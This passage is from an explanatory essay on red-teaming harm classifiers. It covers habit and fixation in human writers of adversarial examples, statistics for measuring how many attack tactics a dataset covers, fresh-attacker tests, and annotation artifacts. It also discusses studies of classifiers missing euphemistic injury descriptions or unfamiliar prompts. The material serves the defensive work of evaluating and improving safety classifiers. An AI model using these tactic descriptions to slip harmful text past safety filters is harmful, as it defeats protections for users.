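A single practice problem made most students overlook the short method. Nearly all students who did ten or fewer could still change methods when the old one failed, but fewer than half could after forty. Each group had only about 14 students, so small differences between groups mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

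A writer whose old tactic is caught by a retrained classifier is like a student facing the problem that needs the short method. If writers behave like these students, those who have used one tactic hundreds of times will find it harder to invent another. Practice also made the students faster. Those given forty practice problems took 18 seconds on the last one, while those given only one problem took 32 seconds on it. In the payment example, extra speed raises r, the yield of the old tactic, so habit and pay both push the writer to keep using it.

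Other people's ideas can have a similar effect. In experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some students first saw a sample design. The measuring-cup experiment had 31 students, 16 of whom saw the sample, and a later experiment tested 13 professional engineers, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-map site.

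The samples contained deliberate faults, which made copying easier to interpret because designers had no good reason to borrow them. Designers who saw a sample were more likely to include its features, even unsuitable ones and even when instructed not to. They also tended to omit what the sample lacked, such as a way for excess liquid to leave the measuring cup. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

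In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tested whether the same thing happens when there is no practical problem to solve. They asked students to invent animals for another planet and draw as many as they could in 20 minutes. Half the students first spent 90 seconds looking at three invented animals, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. In the first experiment, which had 94 participants, 37% of the animals these students drew had tails, compared with 15% in the group that saw no examples. Averaged over the three features, the rates were 24% and 11%. Students in both groups drew about three animals each, so counting ideas would not have revealed the difference.

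A second experiment put a 23-minute delay between the samples and the drawing, and the effect did not shrink significantly. In a third, with 20 students in each group, the researchers varied the instructions. The samples' features appeared at these average rates:

- 16% among students who saw no samples
- 25% among students who saw them and received the usual instructions
- 33% among students who were told that samples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible
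- 44% among students who were asked for similar ideas

The experiment gives no sign that asking for originality helps. It doesn't show that asking backfires either, because the difference between 25% and 33% could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues concluded that the students remembered the samples and copied from them unintentionally.

Marsh (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same copying in three more experiments. Results for design have been less consistent. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes how Purcell and colleagues ran repeat experiments with Jansson and Smith's problems and found fixation only when the samples drew on principles from the designers' own expertise. Writers with a background in fiction might therefore be especially prone to fixate on a literary device, though that is a guess.

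Warnings have had mixed results. When Luchins told some participants "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short method (Futility Closet, *The Einstellung Effect*, 2022). But a later paper on the same task, quoted by Psychology Software Tools, calls most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit "quite ineffective".

In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave twelve teams of engineering students a short lecture on fixation after one design task and before the next. The teams copied fewer of the samples' faults after the lecture (p = 0.025), but more after a second technique, in which they invented bad ideas and tried to turn them into good ones. Every team had the lecture and the technique in the same order, so practice and tiredness could account for part of both results. The teams also counted their own copied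 faults.

None of these experiments involved people trying to fool a model, and there appears to be no direct test of fixation in writers of adversarial examples. The closest is a survey by Parmar and colleagues of ten students who wrote ordinary questions. Applying the experiments' findings to paid writers is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the effects appeared in tasks as different as arithmetic puzzles, engineering and drawing.

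Redwood's researchers on the injury project also reused a design that worked, the gentle scene with a sudden burst of violence. They were presumably not paid per example, so pay is unlikely to explain the repetition. Habit could explain it, although they may simply have wanted more examples of a failure that interested them.

If habit explains the repetition, a large dataset should show that writers have different favourite tactics and keep using them for a while after they stop working. A writer who repeats a tactic only for the money should drop it soon after it earns less. Researchers could look for this difference by recording the writer, time and tactic for every attempt, including failed ones.

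### Which causes a project can change

A project controls its payment, scoring rule and instructions. In the invented example, a writer who searches for a new tactic gives up six examples, so a bonus for finding one would have to be worth more than six ordinary payments. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as new. A project that wants egregious examples can accept only those that score low and pay more when the injury is clearer. A project can also give each writer different samples, or none. Experiments that vary the instructions give some idea of how well such changes work.

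A project can do much less to change writers' habits. Asking writers to be original is easy, but the third experiment by Smith and colleagues is a reason not to rely on it. A project can instead work around habit by recruiting more writers and limiting how much each contributes, which would stop one person's favourite tactic from filling the dataset. Retraining the classifier early, before writers have used the same tactic hundreds of times, might also make it easier for them to switch.

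A project can't make new tactics easy to find by changing writers' pay. If a search takes an hour, either the project pays for that hour or the writer works it unpaid, and some searches will produce nothing.

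## How to measure whether a dataset covers only a few tactics

A developer can measure how narrow a dataset is before spending money on bonuses or new writers. The developer first counts the examples from each writer. Two people then tag a random sample by tactic, and the developer uses their tags to calculate how much a few tactics dominate. Text similarity measures can catch near-duplicates that the sample missed. Finally, people who have never seen the data attack the same target model, because analyzing the existing examples can't reveal a tactic that none of the writers tried.

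Many researchers check whether a dataset covers a list of risk categories, which is easier than measuring how many tactics it covers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people, most of them academics, who had built or reused datasets for red-teaming language models. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published list of risks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly scores coverage by counting how many of six preset threat categories an attack program has succeeded in.

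A writer can cover every subject on a list of harms with a single tactic, though. The story of the button and the crate works just as well with poison or a falling lift. Some of the people interviewed had noticed this kind of repetition in datasets they reused. One said that a popular collection, BeaverTails, nominally covered more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences described the same action in different words. Another, who had run contests to attack models, said that you can "never say this is representative", because new exploits keep appearing.

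### Counting by writer and tagging by tactic

Counting how many examples each writer supplied requires no judgement. If a small group supplied most of them, as a sixth of the workers did in Anthropic's collection, the developer should keep a record of who wrote each tagged example.

Two people can read perhaps fifty examples together and draft a list of tactics, with a definition and one example for each. They then separately tag a new random sample. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a tactic that makes up 1% of the data. An extra sample with the same number of examples from each writer will help them find rarer tactics, but they should calculate each tactic's share of the data from the random sample.

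A tag is a reader's guess about why the text fooled the classifier. Taggers can test doubtful guesses by editing the text. If replacing "wine-colored wetness" with "blood" raises the score sharply, the description probably fooled the classifier.

Raw agreement between taggers looks better than it is when one tactic dominates. Suppose five tactics have shares of 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Two people who assigned tags at random in those proportions would still agree on 43% of the examples. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

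kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the taggers agree on 80% of the examples, kappa is (0.80 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.65.

Taggers may reach a kappa of only about 0.66 on a difficult category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied 1,546 wrong answers that twelve language models gave to maths problems. Two people with the same definition and example reached that kappa when they judged a sample of the answers for one type of failure, which was to notice part of a problem and then drop or misuse it.

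Beesetty also had a language model look for evidence of several types of failure in each answer, and half the answers had evidence of more than one. A program then gave each answer the first category that matched, so the share of answers labeled noticed-then-dropped ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order in which the program tried the categories. Similarly, a sentence can use two tactics by hinting at a wound and also describing it in metaphors. Taggers should record both, and whoever calculates the shares can count each as half an example.

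A language model can tag far more examples than two people, but it needs the right instructions. In Beesetty's study, the model's first set of labels for this failure barely matched those of the second human reviewer (kappa 0.15). When the model received the reviewers' instructions word for word, kappa rose to 0.64. This comparison is worth running before trusting a model to tag the rest of a dataset.

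Even perfect agreement would not settle how finely to divide the tactics. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) reports that published lists of model errors mostly have 8 to 20 categories, whether the researchers examined ten thousand failures or three hundred thousand. That range may partly reflect how many categories people find convenient. The paper also groups failures by what would fix them, which suggests a practical rule for classifiers that two devices can share a tag if training on one teaches the classifier to catch the other.

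### The effective number of tactics

The effective number of tactics summarises the shares in one figure:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is the share of one tactic. For shares of 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and three times 0.0025, which add up to 0.43. One divided by 0.43 gives an effective number of about 2.3, so the dataset is as concentrated as one with 2.3 equally common tactics. Five equally common tactics would give an effective number of 5. The 0.43 is also the chance that two randomly chosen examples use the same tactic, which is the 43% used in the calculation of kappa.

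Some researchers use a formula based on entropy, which gives rare tactics more weight. For these shares it gives 3.0. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports an effective count of 1.9 for one attack program and 4.6 for another. The first program used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, so it could not score above 1.35 under the sum-of-squares formula, and figures from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

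Neither formula measures coverage. Suppose the five shares come from 500 examples, 300 of which seem to use the most common tactic. A closer reading shows that five of those 300 each use a different tactic, none of them among the original five. The number of tactics rises from five to ten, which matters a great deal for worst-case reliability, but the effective number rises only from 2.33 to 2.39. A developer therefore needs to report the number of tactics as well.

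Calculating the effective number of tactics for each writer can help explain why a dataset is narrow. If most writers score close to 1 but the whole dataset scores 10, individuals are repeating themselves and more writers would help. If every writer uses the same three tactics, new writers recruited and instructed in the same way will probably use them too, so the samples in the instructions are one of the first things to check.

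### Similarity between texts

Tagging is slow, so researchers often use measures that a program can calculate for the whole dataset. The simplest divides the number of different words, or different pairs of neighbouring words, by the total. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that this figure falls as a text gets longer, because each extra word is more likely to have appeared already. Comparisons between datasets therefore need samples of equal length. Self-BLEU, a related measure, scores how much each text overlaps with the others. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses a single-word version as its main measure of variety in attacks, to match earlier research.

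Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can average the distance between all pairs of examples, or measure the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour distance detects repetition better. If a dataset consisted of 250 copies of one sentence and 250 copies of a very different one, the average distance would be large, even though each example's nearest neighbour would be an exact copy. A program can also group the embeddings into clusters and count the clusters.

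All of these measures respond mainly to wording and subject, and a tactic is neither. Claret pools on the floor and ruby threads down a sleeve share a tactic but almost no vocabulary. Fifty paraphrases of that kind can look diverse. The opposite error is also possible, as two invented examples show:

- "If the rope snapped, the climber would hit the rocks. The rope snapped."
- "The rope snapped, and the climber never walked again."

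The sentences share most of their words, but one sets up a condition and the other mentions a consequence.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested how well such measures detect varied content. They asked crowdworkers to write some sets of replies with varied content and others with similar content, varying the wording in both. One set of similar replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Measures based on distinct words and phrases were poor at telling the two kinds of set apart. Measures that used language models did better, and human ratings did better still.

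The human raters tended to mark down varied sets that were badly written, and they struggled to judge more than ten replies at once. Having people tag examples one at a time is therefore safer than asking them how diverse a large dataset looks.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that varied embeddings do not necessarily mean varied attack styles. Attack length can also affect embedding-based measures. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an attack program through three training runs. The average distance between its attacks on the same target behaviour fell by more than a third in each run, which suggests growing repetition. But the attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and comparing attacks of similar length changed the interpretation. The study did not measure how many human strategies the attacks covered.

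Clusters often form around subjects, such as swords or poison, rather than tactics. Their number depends on the analyst's settings and can also depend on how many failures there are to sort. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.864) and took this as a sign that the clusters captured real variety. But a model that fails more often also supplies more failures to cluster, which could produce some of the correlation. This is a reason for caution when a project cites a higher cluster count as proof that new instructions widened coverage.

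The tagged sample provides a check on any of these measures. If two examples of the same tactic are on average no closer than two examples of different tactics, the measure does not distinguish between tactics, though it can still find near-duplicates. A tagger who reads a few examples from each cluster may also find tactics that the random sample missed.

### Estimating what the writers have not yet shown

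The tags also allow a rough estimate of how often the same writers would produce something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is:

chance that the next example uses an unseen tactic ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of tactics that appear exactly once, and n is the number of examples. With five such tactics among 500 examples, the estimate is 1%.

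Removing one of the 500 examples at random shows why this works. The removed example's tactic will be missing from the other 499 only if no other example uses it, which is true for five of the 500. If the examples are independent draws, their order doesn't matter, so the removed example could just as well have been the last one collected. The chance that the last example used a new tactic was therefore about 1%, and the chance for the next one is about the same or slightly lower.

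*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by having a program feed it huge numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists use the same method to judge how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* treated each path an input can take through the software as a species. In a test of an image-processing library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million.

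Even so, the fuzzer had found only an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach. That estimate comes from a second formula, which uses the numbers of species seen once and seen twice to estimate how many remain unseen. Tactics could show the same gap. When f₁ tactics appear once and none appear twice, the formula gives f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 unseen tactics. For the 500 examples, that is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10, as many as the writers have already used.

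Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to reports from people testing software before its release, to gauge the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody has reported. The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is too high only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%, but it was too low in 47% of the samples.

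They also require reports of real encounters, not a list with one entry per defect. Removing near-duplicates from adversarial data would similarly make common tactics look rare, so the count should come from the original submissions.

A low Good-Turing estimate is still weak evidence of coverage, because it applies only to what the same writers would do next with the same pay, instructions and target model. Böhme likewise limits the method's claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. In Böhme's example, even a thorough survey of the world's other rainforests will miss many species that live only in Madagascar. Similarly, counting the rarest tactics of Anthropic's crowdworkers could not have revealed role-play, because they never used it.

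A search can also seem nearly finished just before it finds much more. Böhme's fuzzer seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths shortly before six hours. Then it suddenly found many more, and it ended the week with 5,392. A tip from a colleague could similarly lead a group of writers to many new tactics just when they seemed to be running out.

The estimate also assumes that the examples are independent, so writers who repeat their own tactics cause a different error. If one writer invents a tactic and submits it 25 times, the tactic no longer counts as rare, although only one person has thought of it. Böhme describes a version of the method for surveys in which one trap can catch several species. A developer can use this version by treating each writer as a trap and each tactic as a species.

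Suppose the 500 examples came from 20 writers. Sixteen used the most common tactic, twelve used the next, and only one writer used each of the other eight. Of the 36 pairs of a writer and a tactic, eight involve a tactic that nobody else used, so the estimate is now 8/36, or 22%, instead of 1%. The 22% is roughly the chance that a tactic used by a new writer would be new to the dataset, if the new writer resembles the others.

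No published study appears to apply unseen-species estimates to attacks on language models. The closest work is by Arbuzov and colleagues, who study language models' errors in general. They propose that within one setting, the number of known error types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At that maximum rate, their working figures imply that finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures. But they derived those figures from the final totals in published studies, and they note that nobody has yet measured how the number of types grows within a single setting. A project that tags its examples by tactic and records when each arrived could plot how the number of known tactics grows.

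### The test with fresh attackers

A more direct test is to bring in people who have not seen the data and find out whether they succeed with tactics it lacks. They should attack the same version of the target model and differ from the original writers in ways that might matter, such as occupation, first language or knowledge of how classifiers work. They need the definition of harm but should not see sample attacks, because these could steer them towards tactics already in the dataset. They also need enough time. Redwood's researcher took about an hour to find the scene with the exploding heart, so a twenty-minute session might miss similar failures.

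Afterwards, somebody mixes the new successes with old examples, and the taggers apply the same list of tactics without knowing which are which. When a tactic seems new, they should search the untagged part of the dataset before concluding that it is. The main result is the share of the fresh attackers' successes that use a new tactic. (Testing a trained classifier on examples by unseen writers answers a separate question, about how well the classifier generalises.)

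A small test can rule out only large gaps. If 30 independent successes include no new tactic, new tactics could still account for up to about 10% of all successes, at the 95% confidence level. If a few people produced most of the 30, the test is even weaker.

The overlap between the two groups' tactics can also be used to estimate the total number of tactics, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention. If the original writers used ten tactics and the fresh attackers used eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 10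 × 8 / 4 = 20. The real total is probably higher, because both groups are likely to find the most obvious tactics, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. This method also seems to be untried on attacks against language models.

The test can include an attack program, but the program should not replace people. The program in *GPT-Red* (2026) had a much higher success rate than human red-teamers, but the paper acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack the program misses.

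### Signs that collection should continue

If the aim is worst-case reliability, a single fresh attacker who succeeds with a missing tactic is reason enough to continue. If the aim is to reduce average error, it also matters how often people would use that tactic in practice. Several other signs are cheaper to look for:

- New writers keep adding tactics, even though the established writers have stopped.
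- Many of the tactics come from only one writer each.
- The effective number falls as the dataset grows, which means that the latest examples are mostly repetition.
- Taggers often choose "other", or keep disagreeing about similar examples, which may mean that their list lacks a tactic.

More examples from the same people would do little to fix most of these problems. If new writers are still adding tactics, the money is better spent on recruiting more writers. If the latest examples mostly repeat earlier ones, the developer should change the writers' task before buying more. If none of the signs appears and the fresh attackers find nothing new, the developer can reasonably stop collecting examples against that version of the target model. A retrained model needs a new test, because tactics that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

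## What narrow adversarial data does to a classifier

Suppose two tactics make up 90% of the examples that a group of writers submits but cause only 30% of the classifier's failures in deployment. The developer sets aside 1,000 of the examples for testing and trains on the rest. After training, the classifier catches both tactics every time but is otherwise unchanged. The old classifier missed all 1,000 test examples and the new one misses 100, so measured failures have fallen by 90%. But 700 of every 1,000 failures in deployment remain, so real failures have fallen by only 30%.

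Choosing the test examples at random doesn't prevent this error, because they then have the same mix of tactics as the training data. For each tactic k, let tₖ be its share of the test examples, uₖ its share of the old classifier's failures in use, and cₖ the fraction of those failures that the new classifier catches:

measured improvement = t₁c₁ + t₂c₂ + … + tₖcₖ

real improvement = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + uₖcₖ

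The two figures agree if each tactic has the same share of the test as of real failures, or if training helps equally with every tactic. Narrow data makes both unlikely. The tactics with the most examples have the largest shares of the test, and the classifier was also trained on them the most, so a large t tends to go with a large c.

The gap shrinks if training on some tactics helps with others. If the classifier in the example also learned to catch half of the remaining failures, the measured improvement would be 95% and the real one 65%. A developer who has tagged the test set by tactic, and roughly knows what share of failures in use each tactic causes, can substitute those shares for t. This doesn't help with tactics that have no test examples, because their c is unknown.

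### Learning the harm or learning the style

The example assumes that the classifier really learned to catch the two tactics. It could get the same test result by learning a telltale sign, a surface feature of the collected examples that gives away their label or origin. (Researchers usually call this an annotation artifact.)

In the injury project, the word-replacement tool left strange wording in some snippets, such as "perchance encounter That Lone Wanderer". Most of the tool-assisted training examples were injurious, while few of the ordinary snippets were. A classifier could therefore reduce its training errors by raising the score of anything oddly worded, without getting better at recognising injuries. It would then do well against the same writers using the same tool, but worse against somebody who used the same tactics in smoother prose, and it would start rejecting clumsy but harmless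 passages.

To tell the two kinds of learning apart, a developer needs texts in which the harm and the style do not go together:

| | In the writers' style | In a different style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, using a tactic from the training data | Either kind of learning catches it | Only learning the harm catches it |
| Harmless | Learning the style causes a false positive | Neither kind causes a false positive |

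A test set that combines adversarial examples with ordinary harmless text covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both kinds of learning give the right answer. Writers can fill the bottom-left cell by changing their own successful examples just enough to make them harmless. For example, a passage in which a man looks down at the wine-colored wetness on his shirt becomes harmless if he has just knocked over his glass. New writers can fill the top-right cell by reading a plain description of the tactic, without samples, and writing their own versions.

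The analysts who wrote hate speech examples for Dynabench made minimal changes for about half of their entries in the last three of four rounds. Kiela and colleagues say this reduced the risk of overfitting to a small pool of writers.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages for classifiers that check chat models' replies, similarly pairs safe and harmful prompts with safe and harmful responses. The best classifier it tested was more likely to flag a response if the prompt was harmful, whether or not the response was harmful. It also tended to miss harmful responses to safe prompts. Since the harm in these responses is usually evident from the response itself, the classifier seems to have been using the prompt as a shortcut. A training set in which harmful prompts mostly came with harmful responses would encourage this shortcut, though the benchmark does not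 establish where it came from.

### What the injury classifier had learned

After publishing their results, Redwood's researchers looked at how their classifier scored tool-assisted rewrites that it had not trained on. At a 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of them as harmless. Labellers had marked about two-thirds of them injurious, so the classifier missed at least 98% of the injurious ones. The researchers concluded that their models were too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

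Adversarial training doubled the time that an attack took, but a slight rise in the score of anything that resembled the training attacks would have been enough to do this. The final test used a threshold of about 0.2%, not 50%. If training raised a snippet's score from 0.1% to 1%, the filter would reject it, even though the classifier still rated it almost certainly harmless.

Redwood's researchers suspect that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks and becoming more likely to flag texts that had them. It may not have become more reliable on other texts.

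Ziegler and colleagues did not test this directly, and the published results are mixed. They found that attacks on the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining weaknesses were therefore old ones that training had failed to remove, as one would expect from narrow data. But attacks with the tool also took longer after the classifier had trained only on unaided writing and paraphrases. Signs left by the tool cannot explain that part of the gain, but habits the writers shared could. The unchanged results on ordinary stories are not evidence either way, because such stories would seldom contain the signs. Redwood released its classifiers as well as its data, so other researchers could still test this by writing the two missing groups of texts.

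### Models that recognise the writer

One cue a classifier can learn is who wrote an example. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this in three non-adversarial datasets whose creators had recorded the writer of each example: MNLI (natural language inference), OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

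The researchers first trained BERT, a language model, on each dataset, with and without a label identifying the writer of each example. They then tested it on examples by writers who were not in the training data. For each dataset, they held out five groups of five writers who had each written few examples, and compared the model's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

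| Dataset | Writers | Examples | Accuracy without and with the writer's identity | Change in accuracy on new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Giving the model the writer's identity improved accuracy in every dataset, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Accuracy on examples by new writers fell sharply for all five groups in OpenBookQA. In the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others.

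A model can also learn to identify who wrote an example. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognize the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, and it reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Those five people had written about 70% of the dataset. In MNLI, the top five had written only about 22%, and the F1 scores for them were all below 0.5.

Some writers produce harder examples than others, which would also lower accuracy on new writers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers held out one prolific writer's examples at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the examples were inherently hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers, but in MNLI it barely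 changed. The model may have learned a writer's favourite subjects as well as their phrasing, but either would inflate accuracy on a test set by the same writers.

Adversarial collections often depend on a few people too, as Anthropic's did, so their random test sets probably have the same fault. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, which is easy if the project has recorded who wrote what. This prevents a classifier from scoring better by recognising individual writers, but it doesn't remove the effect of a tactic or a sample that all the writers share.

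How the writers work may matter as well as who they are. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 people to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and collected 1,225. They measured signs of taking shortcuts, such as working quickly, copying phrases from the passage, placing the correct answer first, and reusing the same words across questions. Questions from the people who took the most shortcuts were easier for deliberately weakened models, such as one that never saw the passage.

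Malaviya and colleagues then trained some models on questions from the third of writers who took the most shortcuts, and others on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. With a measure that combined all the signs, the shortcut-takers' data gave 83.4% accuracy on the other writers' questions, and the random writers' data gave 86.9%. Most of the individual signs were also associated with lower accuracy, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The exception was reusing the same words, the sign closest to repeating a tactic, where the figures were 86.9% and 86.6%. The study is therefore better evidence about low effort than about repetition, since a writer can repeat a tactic while putting in a lot of effort.

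### A randomised comparison with ordinary data

Comparisons between adversarial and ordinary datasets are usually hard to interpret, because different people wrote them at different times about different material. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this by assigning writers at random. The 741 writers wrote questions whose answers appeared in short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a target model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, and each writer earned 75 cents for five questions. Writers with a target model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it.

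The researchers made three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the BERT comparison. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second contained a random sample of the same writers' questions, including ones that had not fooled it, and the third contained questions from the group with no model. Each passage contributed the same number of questions to all three sets. The researchers made three similar sets for ELECTRA, trained three kinds of model on each set, and tested them on three existing adversarial test sets and twelve other question-answering datasets.

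The results for RoBERTa, one of these models, show the general pattern. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training questions | Adversarial test written against RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 |
| Random selection from the same writers | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 |
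| Written with no model | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 |

Training on the questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's score on all three adversarial test sets, even though the writers had not been trying to fool RoBERTa. But it lowered RoBERTa's score on eleven of the twelve other datasets, compared with training on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also required questions that a model got wrong. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the twelve when trained on ordinary questions, and by more than ten points on six of those nine.

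The kinds of questions people wrote may explain this. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask for them. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the incentive to fool the model quickly skews what people write. Training a new model only on the successful questions gives it few examples of the kinds that the earlier model could already answer.

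The random selection, in the middle row of the table, included questions that BERT had answered correctly. RoBERTa did better on all twelve of the other datasets when trained on this selection than when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT, and it did almost as well on the adversarial tests. This suggests keeping failed attacks as well as successful ones when training a harm filter, because the harmful texts that the classifier caught are already written and correctly labeled.

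Picking an answer out of a passage is a different task from recognising harm, so these effects may differ in size for a harm classifier. Their direction matches the offensive-language study by Dinan and colleagues, in which adversarial training data improved performance on adversarial messages and worsened it on ordinary Wikipedia comments. Kaushik and colleagues also collected their questions against fixed models, whereas Wallace and colleagues got better results by collecting over twenty rounds.

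### Whether adversarial examples make a fair test

Researchers also disagree about using adversarial examples to compare models. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a test made of one model's mistakes can leave out skills that the task requires, because that model already has them. They also think such a test rewards models for being different from that model rather than for being better.

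Suppose classifiers A and B are equally good: each misses 100 of the same 1,000 harmful texts, and 20 of those texts fool both. If a developer builds a test from the 100 texts that fool A, then A scores 0% and B scores 80%. Building it from B's mistakes would reverse the scores. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes a related point about individual scores, calling them "meaningless as measures of model capabilities" when the test examples had to fool a particular system.

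*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures these distortions. Most of its evidence comes from a program that removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model, which let the researchers repeat the procedure with 18 models. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but no model scored above 45% after the test was filtered with the strongest one. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when it was used as the filter. Stronger filters also left more examples on which the original labellers had disagreed.

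There is less evidence on examples that people wrote. Phang and colleagues found that the Adversarial NLI test sets were harder for every model, but hardest for the target model. A newly trained copy of RoBERTa, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance. They drew no strong conclusion about datasets of this kind because there were so few.

Dynabench's creators, led by Kiela and including Kaushik, accept much of this criticism. Kiela also worked on the randomised study. The team acknowledges that purely adversarial collection risks producing unnatural data that depends too heavily on one target model. They suggest targeting several different models, and testing on every past round together with any good fixed test set. For training, they recommend mixing adversarial with ordinary data, citing an earlier question-answering study in which a model trained on the mixture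 did as well on ordinary questions as before, or slightly better.

The randomised study supports this advice only in part. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to 23,100 ordinary ones hardly changed RoBERTa's accuracy on new questions similar to the ordinary ones (from 73.5% to 72.6%), but its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 58.2% on SQuAD and from 38.6% to 33.9% on NewsQA. The ordinary data seems to have protected performance on similar questions more than on ordinary questions in general. In the injury project, where about 89% of the final training set was ordinary and the test stories came from a similar source, performance on ordinary stories did not decline. A developer who mixes the two kinds of data should therefore choose ordinary data that resembles what the classifier will receive in use.

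The two sides disagree mainly about whether the standard test should include adversarial examples, and neither wants them to be the only test. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks and hold occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Such a contest is the better way to choose between two classifiers for a harm filter, because attackers will adapt to whichever one the developer uses. Redwood's timed attacks on its four classifiers were a contest of this kind. A stored set of old attacks is still useful for checking that a retrained classifier still catches what it used to.

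### Tests of current safety classifiers

Newer classifiers also perform very differently on familiar and unfamiliar harmful text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of safety classifiers against several platforms' written policies. On Instagram's rules, they averaged F1 scores of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* suggests that developers had given some risks too little attention or too few examples, which is plausible, though misrepresentation may also be harder to judge from text alone. These gaps are between subjects rather than tactics, but they affect measurement in the same way, because a test made up mostly of hate speech would inflate the score.

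*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%. The study suggests that the classifier may have overfitted to patterns in public benchmarks.

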